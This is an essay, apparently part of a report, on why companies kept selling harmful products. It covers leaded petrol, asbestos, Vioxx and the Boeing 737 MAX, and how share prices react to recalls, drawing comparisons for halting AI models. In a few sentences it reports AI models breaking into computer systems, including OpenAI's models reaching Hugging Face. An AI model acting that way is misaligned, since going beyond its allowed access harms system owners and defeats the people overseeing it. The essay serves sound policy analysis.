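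Selikoff's findings gave workers a basis for suing, and in 1973 a US appeals court upheld a verdict against manufacturers that had failed to warn an insulation worker of the danger. Johns-Manville was still profitable when it filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, facing about 16,500 lawsuits. Bankruptcy let it pause the lawsuits and set up a trust to pay victims, and the company survived. Bill Sells, a former manager, later argued that research, warnings and strict dust control could have saved lives and probably the shareholders' money.

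In July 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most remaining uses of asbestos. It estimated that the ban would prevent 202 cancer deaths over 13 years, or 148 if it discounted later deaths, at a cost of $450–800 million. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban, ruling that the EPA had not shown, as the law required, that it had chosen the least burdensome way to control the risk. A standard of proof again kept the product on sale, although by then no one seriously disputed that asbestos caused cancer.

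Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. In March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only type that American companies still imported. Most uses had to end within two years, but some chlorine factories got up to 12 years to replace their equipment. Industry groups challenged the rule before the same appeals court that had overturned the earlier one. The Trump administration said in June 2025 that it would reconsider the ban, but dropped the plan weeks later. At that point the rule was still in force and the court case was continuing.

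### Canada's defence of its exports

Canada protected its mines long after its own builders had largely stopped using asbestos. The federal and Quebec governments funded an institute that promoted chrysotile asbestos abroad as safe if handled properly. When France banned asbestos in 1997, Canada complained to the World Trade Organization. It lost in 2000 and again on appeal in 2001. The judges found that chrysotile causes cancer, that no one had demonstrated that "controlled use" worked, and that a country may base its health policy on a minority scientific opinion.

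Canada also repeatedly blocked attempts to add chrysotile to the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty that requires exporters to warn importing countries about hazardous chemicals. In June 2012 Quebec offered a C$58 million loan to reopen a mine. A new provincial government cancelled the loan that autumn, and the federal government dropped its opposition to the listing. By then the country's last mines had closed, so there was little of the industry left to protect. Canada banned asbestos in 2018.

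The World Health Organization estimates that exposure to asbestos at work still kills more than 200,000 people a year. Russia, Kazakhstan, China and Brazil continue to mine it, mainly for cement roofing and pipes in Asia. A Dutch study cited by Gee and Greenberg estimated that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965, after experts had accepted the mesothelioma evidence, instead of in 1993, it would have avoided 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims.

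### Which pressures mattered most?

Both industries were highly profitable, and stopping would have been expensive. By the late 1930s at least 70% of American petrol contained Ethyl's lead additive, and profits at the asbestos company Turner Brothers peaked at almost £9 million in 1965. But the companies could have offset part of the cost by switching products. In 1933 American military researchers found that petrol with 20% alcohol performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol, though no one published the results. In the 1940s and 1950s many oil refineries insulated with mineral wool instead of asbestos.

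Leaded petrol and asbestos companies used their market power to hold back safer substitutes. Ethyl refused to supply wholesalers that cut prices or sold alcohol blends, until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1940. Asbestos cartels also slowed the spread of alternatives. These companies therefore mainly needed to keep safer competitors out, and rivals did not drive them to take more risks, as rivals might in an AI race.

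Governments helped keep both products on sale by leaving research to the industry and enforcing rules weakly. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered competitors to stop calling leaded petrol dangerous, on the grounds that it was "entirely safe".

The most important pressure was probably that other people bore the harm. A child who lost a few IQ points could not show which company's petrol was responsible, so L, the loss in the halting rule, was close to zero for Ethyl. Stopping would not have been profitable even if the harm had been certain. Asbestos victims could identify a culprit more easily, but they fell ill decades after exposure. In an invented example, if a company expects to pay $1 billion in 30 years and values money 10% less for each year it has to wait, that payment is worth only about $42 million today. A manager who will retire before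 then has even less reason to worry about it.

Doubt mattered mainly because it kept governments from making the companies pay or stop. Needleman recalled a dinner in the 1970s at which, after a good deal of wine, a DuPont scientist told him that the company would not spend $100 million on finding a safer additive because its economists expected petrol sales to level off. Needleman concluded that the scientific debate was only a "shadow play". His memory of one conversation is weak evidence about DuPont's motives, but it fits the company's decision to fight the phase-down in court.

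Both industries stopped because of outside pressure, not because their own research persuaded them to. Leaded petrol lost its market when carmakers needed unleaded fuel, regulators gained the power to act before harm was proven, and publicly funded scientists ended the industry's control of the evidence. Lawsuits, union and media campaigns, cheaper substitutes and national bans gradually ended asbestos sales in rich countries. In poorer countries, where those forces were weaker, both products stayed on sale for longer.

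### Where the comparison with AI fails

Lead and asbestos harmed people slowly and diffusely, while many AI harms would be sudden and visible. For example, it did not take decades of evidence to establish that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Stalling also protects a developer less if an accident can happen within days of a warning. However, evidence about AI can still arrive too late. Developers replace their models every few months, so by the time outsiders have documented a fault, the company can reply that the new model is better.

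Leaded petrol and asbestos were also easier to withdraw than a frontier AI model. Regulators could reduce the lead in petrol each year and watch blood lead levels fall, even though they could not undo the damage already done. If someone steals a dangerous model, or the model itself causes a catastrophe, it may be too late to limit the harm by phasing the model out. Waiting for Kehoe's kind of proof is therefore riskier for AI than it was for petrol.

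AI companies have so far been more open about danger than the asbestos manufacturers were. Anthropic and OpenAI have published alarming test results and disclosed break-ins by their own models, whereas Simpson and Brown wanted as little publicity as possible. AI companies' customers also lack a harmless substitute, as alcohol was for lead in petrol and mineral wool was for asbestos, because the abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones that make it useful.

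The closest parallel to an AI pause is the year when Ethyl stopped selling leaded petrol. Visible deaths prompted the halt, and a committee with seven months to report looked for illness in adults who had used the fuel for two years at most. An AI developer that pauses after its model breaks into a computer could make the same mistake by resuming training once tests show that the model no longer does this, before anyone has looked for dangers that take longer to appear.

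## Why was Vioxx sold for more than four years after the first heart-attack signal?

Leaded petrol and asbestos went on sale before anyone had to show that they were safe, but Merck had to run trials of its painkiller Vioxx and submit the results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In March 2000 one of those trials showed several times as many heart attacks among patients on Vioxx as among those on an older drug. Merck kept selling Vioxx until 30 September 2004, when it withdrew the drug worldwide. By then more than 80 million people had taken it, according to Topol's *Failing the Public Health* (2004), a commentary by a cardiologist who had been calling for a heart-safety trial since 2001.

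### A race with Celebrex

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block both COX-2, an enzyme that helps cause pain and inflammation, and COX-1, a related enzyme that helps protect the stomach lining. Blocking COX-1 can cause ulcers and bleeding. Chemists hoped that a drug that blocked only COX-2 would relieve pain without harming the stomach. Vioxx (rofecoxib) was one such drug. It relieved arthritis about as well as naproxen did, so its main selling point was that it was safer for the stomach.

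The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 for acute pain, osteoarthritis and period pain, as Josefson (2001) reported in *FDA warns Merck over its promotion of rofecoxib*. Celebrex, a similar drug that Pfizer helped to market, had reached American pharmacies a few months earlier. Worldwide sales of this class of drugs grew to roughly $10 billion a year. Merck was also about to lose its patents on several older best-sellers, so it badly needed a new best-seller.

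The makers of Vioxx and Celebrex each wanted a large trial to prove that their drug was gentler on the stomach. The published report on the Celebrex trial claimed fewer ulcers after six months. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of such cases, notes that the researchers already had 12-month results, which showed no advantage. Merck was therefore competing with a drug that looked better in print than it was, and any doubt about Vioxx could send patients to Celebrex.

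Researchers already had a theoretical reason to worry about the heart. In 1999 the pharmacologist Garret FitzGerald and his colleagues reported that Vioxx and Celebrex reduced the body's production of prostacyclin, which stops blood cells called platelets from clumping. Neither drug reduced thromboxane, which makes platelets clump. This imbalance might make clots more likely, and clots cause most heart attacks.

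Ted Mayer, a lawyer for Merck, said the company had sponsored the Vioxx part of this research and included it in its application to the FDA. He was replying to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007), a *BMJ* article by the cardiologist Harlan Krumholz and three colleagues, all of whom had consulted for people suing Merck. Two of the four answered that Merck had left out the outside researchers' main conclusion, that COX-2 played a major role in making prostacyclin.

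### What the VIGOR trial found

Merck's stomach trial, VIGOR, enrolled 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Researchers randomly assigned 4,047 of them to take 50 milligrams of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose the FDA had approved for long-term use. The other 4,029 took a standard dose of naproxen, 500 milligrams twice a day. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug, and half the patients were in the trial for nine months or more.

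The stomach results favored Vioxx. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported confirmed ulcers, bleeding or similar problems in 56 patients on Vioxx and 121 on naproxen. Of these, 16 on Vioxx and 37 on naproxen had severe complications.

The paper gave heart attacks much less space. It reported that 0.1% of patients on naproxen and 0.4% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, without giving the number of cases, and presented the difference as a benefit of naproxen. It also reported that the difference was not significant among the 96% of patients who had no medical reason to take aspirin for their hearts.

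The paper left out heart attacks in three more patients on Vioxx. In December 2005 the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the paper, printed the full numbers in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005). The table is based on that article.

| Patients counted | Heart attacks on Vioxx | Heart attacks on naproxen | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
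| All, as published | 17 | 4 | 4.25 |
| All, with the three omitted cases | 20 | 4 | 5.00 |
| Those with no reason to take aspirin, as published | 9 | 4 | 2.25 |
| Those with no reason to take aspirin, with the omitted cases | 12 | 4 | 3.00 |

Lawyers suing Merck obtained a memorandum dated 5 July 2000 showing that at least two authors had known about the three cases two weeks before they submitted their first revision, and four and a half months before publication. Until then, the editors had assumed that the cases came to light too late for the paper. A computer disk also showed that someone had deleted other heart data from the manuscript two days before the authors first submitted it.

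Merck replied that the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date it had set in advance. The paper counted heart attacks only up to 10 February 2000 but counted stomach problems, which Vioxx was meant to reduce, for longer. Mayer pointed out that Merck had presented the later cases at a public FDA meeting in February 2001, so it hadn't hidden them from the regulator. The paper's authors who did not work for Merck also defended it. But most doctors read journals, not FDA files, and the journal paper left out the three heart attacks.

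In the trial's full results, 21 fewer patients had a severe stomach complication on Vioxx than on naproxen, but 16 more had a heart attack. In total, 47 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or other serious clot, compared with 20 on naproxen, an excess of 27. Death rates were similar, at 0.5% on Vioxx and 0.4% on naproxen.

### Could naproxen explain it?

VIGOR compared Vioxx with naproxen and had no placebo group, so the fivefold difference in heart attacks could mean that Vioxx caused them, that naproxen prevented them, or both. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen, which, like aspirin, makes platelets less likely to clump and so could plausibly protect the heart.

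The difference was probably too large for naproxen's protection alone to explain. The two groups spent almost the same total time in the trial, about 2,700 patient-years each. If Vioxx had no effect on the heart, its group's 20 heart attacks were the normal number for such patients, and naproxen must have prevented 16 of the 20 expected in its own group, or 80%. Aspirin prevents roughly a quarter to a third. When Swiss researchers led by Peter Jüni combined 11 studies of naproxen users in 2004, they found a reduction of about 14%, which would have left about 17 heart attacks in the naproxen group instead of four. The Merck-funded studies showed more protection than the others.

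Because the numbers are small, chance might have exaggerated a real protective effect of naproxen. If naproxen prevented a third of heart attacks and Vioxx had no effect on them, a split at least as lopsided as 20 to 4 would occur in about one in 75 trials. For the published split of 17 to 4, the figure would be about one in 27. The three missing cases therefore made the result look nearly three times as likely under Merck's explanation as it should have.

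The rival explanation is that Vioxx doubles the risk of a heart attack and naproxen has no effect. A split of 20 to 4 is about four times as probable under that explanation as under Merck's, so a manager who began by thinking the two equally likely should then have put the chance that Vioxx was dangerous at about 80%. Though simplified, this calculation uses only numbers that Merck had in July 2000. The evidence wasn't conclusive, but it was easily strong enough to justify a warning.

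After seeing the results, Merck took one precaution in its other trials by telling investigators to let patients take low-dose aspirin for their hearts.

### Selling through the warning

Doctors outside those trials heard a different message. *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman 2005) reports findings from more than 20,000 pages of company documents. Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman and critic of the industry, had no documents from other drug companies, so he could not say whether Merck was worse than its competitors.

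Merck had more than 3,000 sales representatives visiting doctors to discuss Vioxx, and paid them cash bonuses for meeting sales targets. Its training material called doctors' worries about the heart an "obstacle". After the VIGOR trial, Merck told the representatives to show doctors a pamphlet, the Cardiovascular Card, which suggested that Vioxx could be eight to 11 times safer than other anti-inflammatory drugs. The card left out VIGOR's results, and the FDA considered the data behind it unsuitable for judging safety.

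In February 2001 a committee of FDA advisers voted that doctors should be told about the VIGOR findings. Merck responded by ordering its sales representatives not to start discussions of the meeting or the trial. If a doctor asked, they were to say, "I cannot discuss the study with you." When the *New York Times* reported the heart risk that May, Merck told them to use its Cardiovascular Card again. It also ran sales campaigns called Project XXceleration and Project Offense.

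The FDA sent Merck a warning letter on 17 September 2001, accusing it of a campaign that "minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings" of VIGOR, according to BioCentury's *FDA warns Merck on Vioxx promotion* (2001). The FDA wrote that "the situation is not at all clear" on the theory that naproxen protected the heart, and that no adequate controlled studies supported it, as California Healthline's *FDA Warns Merck about ‘Misleading’ Arthritis Drug Ads* reported. The agency told Merck to write to the doctors it had misled.

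Kenneth Frazier, then Merck's general counsel, later argued that the letter was narrower than it sounded. HarrisMartin's *Merck Defends Actions Prior to Vioxx Recall* quotes him saying that it covered a set of speaker programmes, a press release and statements at two medical meetings. He added that the FDA had not claimed Vioxx caused heart attacks. Both points are true. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA Orders Merck to End Vioxx Promotions* (2001) reported that heart specialists were divided at the time.

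The FDA and Merck then negotiated for seven months before the label changed on 11 April 2002. The new text mentioned the heart attacks in VIGOR but called their significance "unknown", and Merck told its representatives to emphasise that word. At the same time the FDA approved Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis, which widened its market. The FDA could not yet order label changes for drugs already on sale, so it had to negotiate with Merck, which could prolong the talks. Congress gave the FDA the power to order label changes and safety trials for such drugs in 2007, partly because of Vioxx.

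Vioxx sales held up, reaching about $2.5 billion in 2003, and Topol puts Merck's advertising to the public at more than $100 million a year. In August 2001 he had called for a trial in patients with heart disease, who often also have arthritis. Merck never ran one, though he argued that it would have cost a fraction of the advertising budget. Whenever studies of medical records found more heart attacks among Vioxx users, the company replied that only randomised trials could settle the matter. Robert Kehoe had similarly defended leaded petrol by demanding proof from research that his own side controlled.

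### The trial that ended sales

Proof of the risk came from APPROVe, a trial Merck ran to find out whether Vioxx could stop growths called polyps from returning in the bowel. It compared 25 milligrams a day with a placebo in about 2,600 people who had had polyps. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on placebo had clot-related events. Allowing for the time people spent in the trial, the risk was 1.92 times as high on Vioxx, according to *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*, and the difference became significant after 18 months.

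*Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* puts the excess in APPROVe at 16 heart attacks, strokes or similar events per 1,000 patients treated for up to three years. The trial gave no one naproxen, so a protective effect of naproxen could not explain the excess. The dose of Vioxx was also half that used in VIGOR. The trial's safety monitors stopped it early, and Merck withdrew the drug within days.

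Merck said it had found no sign of heart problems in people who took Vioxx for less than 18 months. That would have reassured most former users, and it was also useful in court, since many claimants had taken the drug for less time than that.

### When was the evidence strong enough?

Five weeks after the withdrawal, Jüni's team published a cumulative meta-analysis, which combines a drug's trials and recalculates the result as each new trial is added, to show when the evidence became convincing. It covered 18 randomised trials in arthritis or back pain, all sponsored by Merck. Before VIGOR, the combined results showed no excess of heart attacks. By the end of 2000, the trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk was 2.3 times as high on Vioxx as on other treatments (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33).

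The Swiss team concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier. KFF Health News' *Problems With Vioxx Were Known Four Years Before Drug Was Withdrawn* noted that the team also found a raised risk in trials shorter than six months, which contradicted Merck's claim about the first 18 months. Capper reported for Swissinfo that Merck rejected the team's conclusion and said it had been "vigilant in monitoring and disclosing" the drug's heart safety.

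Merck had a serious argument. VIGOR alone supplied 24 of the 52 heart attacks, so the combined result depended heavily on a trial against naproxen. In the trials that compared Vioxx with a placebo, Jüni's team found almost no difference, with a ratio of 1.04. Merck's own pooled analyses also found no excess against placebo. But the placebo trials contained few heart attacks, and their confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 3.12, so they could not rule out a tripling of the risk. Merck treated them as evidence of safety, although they gave little evidence either way.

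A later analysis included only placebo-controlled trials and added those in other diseases. HealthDay's *Rofecoxib Cardiovascular Risk Apparent in Late 2000* reports that the excess risk reached the usual threshold of statistical significance by June 2001, and that by April 2002 the risk was 39% higher on Vioxx. The researchers had all consulted for people suing Merck, and they counted deaths from any cause along with clots. If they were right, though, Merck's best argument had failed ten months before the new label described the risk as unknown.

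David Graham, a drug-safety official at the FDA, and his colleagues used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large health organisation in California, to compare patients who had had a heart attack or sudden cardiac death with similar patients who had not. Vioxx users had a 34% higher risk, according to The Tan Sheet's *Graham Vioxx study*. Naproxen users had a 14% higher risk, which was hard to reconcile with the idea that naproxen protected the heart. Graham's team estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States since 1999, as Mayor (2005) reported in *Rofecoxib caused excess heart disease*.

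That range is uncertain because it comes from an observational study, and the people whose doctors chose Vioxx may already have differed from other patients, for example by being frailer. The Pink Sheet's *FDA/Kaiser Study Revises Cardiovascular Risk For Merck's Vioxx* reports that the team had to revise its data after applying its own enrolment criteria wrongly, and that the study was too small to show how the risk changed with length of use. An earlier version estimated about 27,000 excess cases. Even the lowest of these estimates is very large for a drug whose users could have taken something else.

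Some doctors thought Merck overreacted by withdrawing Vioxx. Maarten Boers, a rheumatologist who had advised Merck's competitors, wrote to the *BMJ* that the evidence did not justify the withdrawal and that ulcers were the larger danger for most patients. In February 2005 an FDA panel voted 17 to 15 that the drug could return to the market, but it never did. The vote supports Merck's claim that the withdrawal was voluntary, since the regulator might well have let the company keep selling the drug. It doesn't excuse what the sales force had told doctors, because doctors needed a clear warning even if the drug was worth selling.

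### What the delay cost Merck

Merck's shares fell by about 27% on the day of the withdrawal, from $45.07 to $33.00, cutting the company's value by roughly $27 billion. They fell nearly another 10% on 1 November 2004, when the *Wall Street Journal* published internal emails suggesting that executives had known of the danger early. Commentators predicted at the time that lawsuits would cost Merck $10–15 billion.

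The fall in the share price doesn't measure what the delay cost Merck, because it includes profits that investors had expected from Vioxx in later years, which Merck would also have lost by withdrawing the drug in 2000. The second fall is closer to a penalty for delay, since investors learned that day about what Merck had known and nothing new about the drug's future sales. By late 2007 the shares were trading above their level before the withdrawal.

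The lawsuits were slow and hard to win. A Texas jury awarded $253 million to Carol Ernst, whose husband had died, but an appeals court later overturned the verdict. Merck won four of five cases in the federal courts and seven of 11 state trials, according to Chemistry World. Heart attacks are common, so a claimant could seldom prove that Vioxx had caused a particular one. Krumholz and his co-authors reported that nearly 30,000 people had made claims by January 2007. That November, Merck agreed to settle most of the claims for $4.85 billion.

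In 2011 Merck agreed to plead guilty to promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis for nearly three years before the FDA approved that use. A parallel civil settlement covered allegations that its representatives had made misleading statements about heart safety "in order to increase sales", in the words of the Department of Justice. The fine and the settlement totaled $950 million. Merck did not admit the allegations about heart safety. In 2016 it also paid $830 million to shareholders who said it had misled them.

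| Payment | Amount | Main date |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement with patients | $4.85 billion | 2008 |
| Criminal fine and civil settlement | $0.95 billion | 2012 |
| Settlement with shareholders | $0.83 billion | 2016 |
| Legal defence | More than $1 billion | 2005–2007 |
| Total | About $7.6 billion | |

### Did the delay pay?

If sales ran at $2.5 billion a year, Merck took in about $9.4 billion between January 2001, when the combined evidence was already strong, and the withdrawal. Merck later paid out $7.6 billion, so before accounting for timing, the delay was profitable only if its margin on those sales exceeded 81%. But most of the payments came years after the sales. If Merck valued money 10% less for each year of waiting, the $7.6 billion was worth about $4 billion when it was selling the drug, and a margin of about 42% was enough.

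Merck didn't publish its profit on Vioxx. Drug companies' overall profits were about 17% of sales, according to Prospect's *How Merck made a killing*, but that is after paying for research, head offices and tax. Merck had already paid for the Vioxx research by 2001, and another pill cost little to make. Advertising took about 4% of sales. If manufacturing took 10%, and the 3,000 representatives sold only Vioxx and cost $200,000 each a year (another 24% of sales), the margin would be 62% and the profit about $5.8 billion. The 10% and the $200,000 are invented figures. On those assumptions, the delay lost money unless later dollars are counted as worth less than earlier ones, in which case it made money.

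This comparison leaves out several things that make the delay look better for Merck. Some people who took Vioxx before 2001 would have sued anyway. Managers also couldn't know in 2001 that the polyp trial would end the drug's sales three years later, and they may have expected the doubt to last until the patent ran out. But Merck also lost some of its reputation, and it could have kept part of its sales by warning doctors early. A strong warning in 2000 was probably the most profitable honest choice, since it would have preserved sales to patients with sensitive stomachs and healthy hearts while avoiding much of the later liability.

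The delay was plainly bad for the public. If Graham's range is right, the $4.85 billion settlement comes to between $35,000 and $55,000 for each extra case of serious heart disease, so Merck bore only a small part of L in the halting rule. The rule's other terms did little to justify the delay. Most patients could have switched to naproxen, ibuprofen or Celebrex, and Graham's team thought that Celebrex would have avoided the extra cases, so r was high. Merck could not argue, as an AI developer might, that a competitor would cause the same harm if it stopped. Competition still gave Merck a reason to keep selling Vioxx, because it stood to lose customers to Celebrex.

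No one at Merck went to prison. Raymond Gilmartin, the chief executive, announced his departure on the day of a congressional hearing on Vioxx in May 2005, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Vioxx Risks Not Part of Sales Pitch, Files Reveal*. Frazier, who had run the legal defence, became chief executive in 2011.

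## What do recalls and voluntary halts do to a company's value?

Merck's shares fell 27% on the day it withdrew Vioxx, and an executive considering halting an AI model may fear a similar loss. But that fall combined the effects of lost profits, expected lawsuits and the news that the drug was dangerous. Since the 1980s, economists have studied product recalls with a method that separates the effect of one piece of news from everything else that moves a share price.

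### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much of a share-price move is due to one piece of news. The researcher takes the share's daily returns over a long period before the news, often 100 to 250 trading days, and measures how it usually moves with the market. This gives an expected return for the day of the news:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's average drift and β is its sensitivity to the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return.

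Suppose a company's α is 0 and its β is 1.5 (invented figures). On the day it announces a recall, the market falls 1% and the company's shares fall 4%. The expected return is −1.5%, so the abnormal return is −2.5%. If the abnormal return typically varies by about 2% a day, a fall of 2.5% could easily be chance, so researchers average over many recalls. Across 100 recalls, the typical error shrinks from 2% to 0.2%, and an average fall of only 0.5% would be unlikely to be chance. Researchers also add up the abnormal returns over several days, because news can leak early or investors can take time to react.

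The method has two weaknesses that matter for halts. Share prices respond only to surprises, so a recall that investors already expect may not move the price on the day it is announced. Investors also learn two things at once from a recall, that the product is defective and that the company is taking it off sale, and only the second is part of C, the cost of halting. Measuring C properly would require comparing the company with an identical one that had the same defect and kept selling.

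### Drug and car recalls

The best-known early study, Jarrell and Peltzman's *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985), examined recalls of drugs and cars, including 63 car recalls between 1975 and 1981. Shareholders lost far more than it cost to destroy the drugs or repair the cars, about twelve times as much by one estimate. Jarrell and Peltzman could not say exactly what made up the difference, but suggested lost sales, spending on quality and lost political influence. Competitors' shares also fell.

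They concluded that such losses were enough to deter companies from making hazardous products. But the loss comes when the company announces the recall, so the company loses value for admitting a defect as well as for having one. Before a car goes on sale, a manager who expects to lose twelve times the repair bill has a strong reason to make it safe. Once the defect exists, the same expectation is a reason to keep quiet, unless the manager thinks being found out later would cost even more.

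Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls. They corrected problems in the sample, such as recalls that coincided with other news about the company, and found little evidence that recalls had reduced carmakers' value. They did not dispute the results for drugs.

Drug and car recalls differ for good reasons. Bernon, Bastl and colleagues (2018), in *Product recalls*, point out that dealers can quickly replace a faulty car part, while a dangerous drug may never return to the market and its maker may never recover the research costs. A six-week delay in training an AI model is more like the car repair, while shelving a finished model is more like withdrawing a drug, although the developer can reuse much of the work.

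Later estimates vary widely. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024), in *Product Recall*, reviewed marketing research on recalls and found reported losses ranging from 0.24% to 17.36%. Some studies found no effect, and one study of food recalls reported a rise of 6.06%. The largest loss comes from research on Firestone tyres and the Ford Explorer, a case that involved many deaths. Across 612 vehicle recalls between 2009 and 2019, the maker lost an average of 0.22% of its value over three days, which is $110 million for a company worth $50 billion. The losses were larger when regulators had investigated for longer and smaller when the model had been on sale longer.

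Companies seem to lose more value when they recall more dangerous products. Qi and Bovay (2026), in *New Evidence on the Effects of Food Safety Recalls on Stock Prices*, studied the most serious class of meat and poultry recalls by listed American companies. The average loss was 1.49%, but it reached 2.47% after 20 days for large recalls and 4.0% for recalls caused by contamination. Bernon and colleagues also found that the level of hazard affected the loss in a sample of 296 recalls from several industries.

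The fall in a company's share price after a recall may not last. In *Product recalls and security prices*, a study of 1,460 American recalls between 1990 and 2014, shares fell by a statistically significant amount on announcement, but the loss was no longer significant over longer periods. Rivals' shares rose briefly, whereas Jarrell and Peltzman had found that they fell. If only one company has a defect, its rivals can win its customers, but if the defect suggests a problem with the whole industry, investors may expect new rules and lower sales for everyone. A break-in by one developer's model could help or hurt other AI companies for the same reasons.

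Jovanovic, in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, used share-price reactions to estimate that reputation accounts for 8.3% of a company's value. In his model, a recall lowers the company's value, which then climbs steadily until the next defect. His ideal policy is a tax on recalls combined with a steady subsidy, which would encourage companies to make better products. But the model treats a recall as the result of a defect. Real companies often have some choice about whether and when to recall a product, and a tax would give them another reason to wait.

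### Do investors punish a prompt recall?

In *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, Yubo Chen, Shankar Ganesan and Yong Liu (2009) studied 153 recalls of American consumer products between 1996 and 2007. They compared proactive recalls, in which the company acted early, with passive ones, in which it acted, for example, only after reports of injuries. Investors reacted more negatively to the proactive recalls, whatever the type of company or product.

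Their explanation is that investors can't see how bad a defect is, so they infer it from the company's behaviour. Suppose investors think a quarter of defects are serious and will cost the company $1 billion, while the rest will cost $100 million (all numbers are invented). The expected cost of a defect is then $325 million. Suppose also that companies act at once on 80% of serious defects but only 30% of minor ones. After a prompt recall, investors raise their estimate of the chance that the defect is serious from 25% to 47%, and the expected cost rises to about $524 million. If the company waits, the estimate falls to about 9% and the expected cost to about $178 million. A company that recalls promptly is therefore worth less the next day than if it had waited, even if the recall prevented injuries.

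Two other explanations are possible. Companies may act early mainly when a defect is serious, in which case investors are right to mark the shares down and are reacting to the defect rather than the timing of the recall. In a passive recall, reports of injuries may also have lowered the share price weeks before the announcement. An event study that starts two days before the announcement would leave out that earlier loss and so understate how much the company lost by waiting.

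Other researchers found different results. Bernon and colleagues found no confirmed difference between proactive and passive recalls, and share prices rose after some proactive recalls. They also cite a 2013 study of China in which investors punished passive recalls significantly more, apparently because they saw companies that acted early as more responsible.

The effect may also depend on how long investors hold the shares. *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*, a Marketing Science Institute summary, reports that across 280 recalls, companies did best in the long run if they started the recall voluntarily, tried to remedy the harm and showed commitment to the brand. Long-run results are less certain than three-day results because much more unrelated news affects the share price over a year. If a share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2% a day, the standard deviation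 over 250 trading days is about 32%.

*Recall Campaign Timing* (2025) reports a similar conflict among car companies between 2010 and 2015. A company could benefit from issuing a recall later than its competitors, though the benefit shrank as the delay grew, while going first had advantages for sales. Taking a long time to resolve a recall hurt the company.

Astvansh and colleagues reported in 2024 that no one had published a meta-analysis of the causes or consequences of recalls. Sikdar's doctoral dissertation, *From Product Recalls to Recovery* (2024), includes one on voluntary recalls. Sikdar found that share prices typically fell after them, but by less in countries whose people dislike uncertainty and by more in countries that accept steep hierarchies or emphasise the long term. China usually scores high on hierarchy and long-term thinking, so this result is hard to reconcile with the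 2013 study unless Chinese investors punish voluntary recalls heavily and passive ones even more heavily. In a separate study of 120 recalls in eight countries, he found that an apology reduced the fall, especially when the recall was severe.

Based on this research, the best guess is that a company that voluntarily halts a model would lose a modest amount of value in the short term. But most of the research covers cars, food and household goods, whose faults don't make them more attractive to customers. A developer that halts a model because of its hacking skills also tells investors that the model is powerful, which they may consider good news.

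### Tylenol and the 737 MAX

Tylenol is the standard example of a recall that worked. In late September 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after someone put cyanide into capsules of the painkiller. Its maker, Johnson & Johnson, stopped advertising it. On 5 October, six days after the first deaths, the company recalled about 31 million bottles, worth more than $100 million at retail. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from about 35% to 8%. The company brought the capsules back in November in packages with three seals, and within a year the brand had regained most of its lost sales.

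Shareholders lost money at first. The economist Mark Mitchell estimated in a 1989 event study that the poisonings had reduced Johnson & Johnson's value by $1.24 billion, about twelve times the retail value of the recalled bottles. Most of that loss was probably due to the deaths, which would have frightened customers even without a recall. The recall and the new packaging probably helped the company recover.

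Few warning signs are this easy to act on. The poisoner was an outsider, so the company could stop selling the capsules without admitting a fault in its own work. Customers could also check the solution themselves by looking for a broken seal. An AI developer has to admit that its own model is the problem, and customers can't check the repair.

Boeing had a warning sign about the design of its 737 MAX on 29 October 2018, when one flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines how pilots should respond, and the planes kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

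That December the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of roughly 45 years. The public did not learn of the estimate until a congressional hearing a year later. On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March. US airlines could not fly it again until the FAA cleared it in November 2020, 20 months after grounding it.

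Boeing's share price shows how little pressure investors put on the company to stop earlier. The shares fell 6.6% on the day of the first crash, when the whole market was also falling. By 1 March 2019 they had risen about 31% to a record high. They fell about 11% in the two trading days after the second crash, cutting Boeing's value by roughly $27 billion. Boeing later estimated the direct cost of the grounding at around $20 billion, and in 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, partly to airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA.

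The FAA's estimate would have given Boeing little financial reason to ground the planes itself. The estimate assumed a future fleet of about 4,800, but fewer than 400 planes were in service at the time, so on its assumptions the chance of another crash in the four months after the first was only about 1%. The grounding cost Boeing about $1 billion a month, so a voluntary two-month halt might have cost $2 billion. If a second crash would cost $20 billion, then under the rule from the first section, halting makes financial sense only when the chance of that crash is above 10%. A company that looked only at money and trusted the estimate would have kept the planes flying. That would have been a mistake, because the estimate was almost certainly too low.

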